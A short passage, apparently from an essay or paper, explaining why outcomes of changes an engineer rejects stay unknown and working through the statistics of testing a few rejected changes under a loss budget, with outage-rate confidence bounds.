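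This method provides no information about changes that the engineer never approves. The company could try a few of them under a limit on its total loss, as conservative bandit rules do, but the limit might allow very few trials. If an outage means losing nine hours and the company will risk losing 45, it can try five rejected changes picked at random. Even if all five are harmless, the outage rate among rejected changes could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 60 harmless trials to bring that figure below 5%. For a change that might permanently destroy customers' data, even one trial could be too risky, and the company would have to rely on simulation and the engineer's judgement.
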